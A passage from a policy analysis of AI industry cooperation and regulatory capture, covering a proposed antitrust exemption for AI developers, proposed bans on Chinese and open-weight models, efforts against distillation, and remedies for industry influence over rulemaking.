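The sponsors expect some of the cooperation to happen through industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, the Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no start-ups or smaller companies. A group like this could set limits that suit its members without hearing from the firms most likely to challenge them.

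Support for the bill extends well beyond the largest developers. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists as endorsers Google, several AI safety groups and an organisation that helps hospitals share information about security threats. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

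The requested exemption comes closer than any of the safety laws to the kind of regulatory capture that keeps new firms out, because it would let incumbents agree to limit competition. It would count as capture only if Congress granted it because of industry influence and the public lost more from weaker competition than it gained in safety.

### Limits on Chinese and open-weight models

In March 2025, OpenAI asked more directly for protection from particular competitors. In a submission to the White House, it described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks.

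Such a ban has a security rationale. DeepSeek's own service sends customers' data to China, and a downloaded model could contain hidden flaws. But a downloaded model that runs on a customer's own computers need not send anything to China, so the privacy argument does not justify banning it. A ban would also remove some of the cheapest alternatives to OpenAI's products. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 to ban all imports of Chinese AI technology. Other legislators proposed to keep DeepSeek off government devices, which would address the most sensitive uses and leave private customers free to choose.

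The Schiff and Banks bill would help American companies act together against distillation. Its sponsors say that foreign developers have sent American models millions of queries and trained rival models on the answers. The companies have a commercial reason to stop this, and also a safety reason, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. The bill mainly concerns China and other hostile countries. It would generally not cover an American start-up that distilled a model, unless the copying created one of the dangers the bill lists. Even so, companies that shared lists of suspicious customers could cut off a legitimate competitor by mistake.

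Leading developers have shown less interest in restricting American open-weight models. OpenAI released some in August 2025 and joined Google in supporting them in the July 2026 letter. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised officials to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet, because it had too little evidence of their added risk. Critics now worry more about the indirect effect of testing rules on these models. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Strict testing could have that effect on open-weight developers, but this doesn't show that Amodei supports it for that reason.

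### Proposed remedies

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical experts in government and civil society, and non-industry funding for AI research. They also want stricter ethics and disclosure rules, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has yet tested these measures on AI policy.

Research on other federal rules suggests that better access may not be enough. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former environmental regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Universities and civil society groups already supply more evidence than businesses do in AI comments. Yet other studies they cite found that businesses and other well-resourced groups had a disproportionate influence on final rules. However, in one analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments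 came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited well-resourced groups only to reject what they said.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts whether AI companies needed an antitrust exemption. Most said no, but many wanted antitrust agencies to explain what kinds of cooperation were legal. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Companies can already ask the Justice Department or the FTC to review a plan, but according to Just Security, an answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency.

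Felstead had suggested in Lawfare in March that Congress could copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The sponsors of the Schiff and Banks bill say this exemption has worked for a decade. That somewhat supports the information-sharing part of their bill, but it has little bearing on agreements to delay products.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reached specified levels of capability. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other, so they would need no exemption. Congress, rather than the competing companies, would decide when development had to stop. He considers this the least likely option in the near term.
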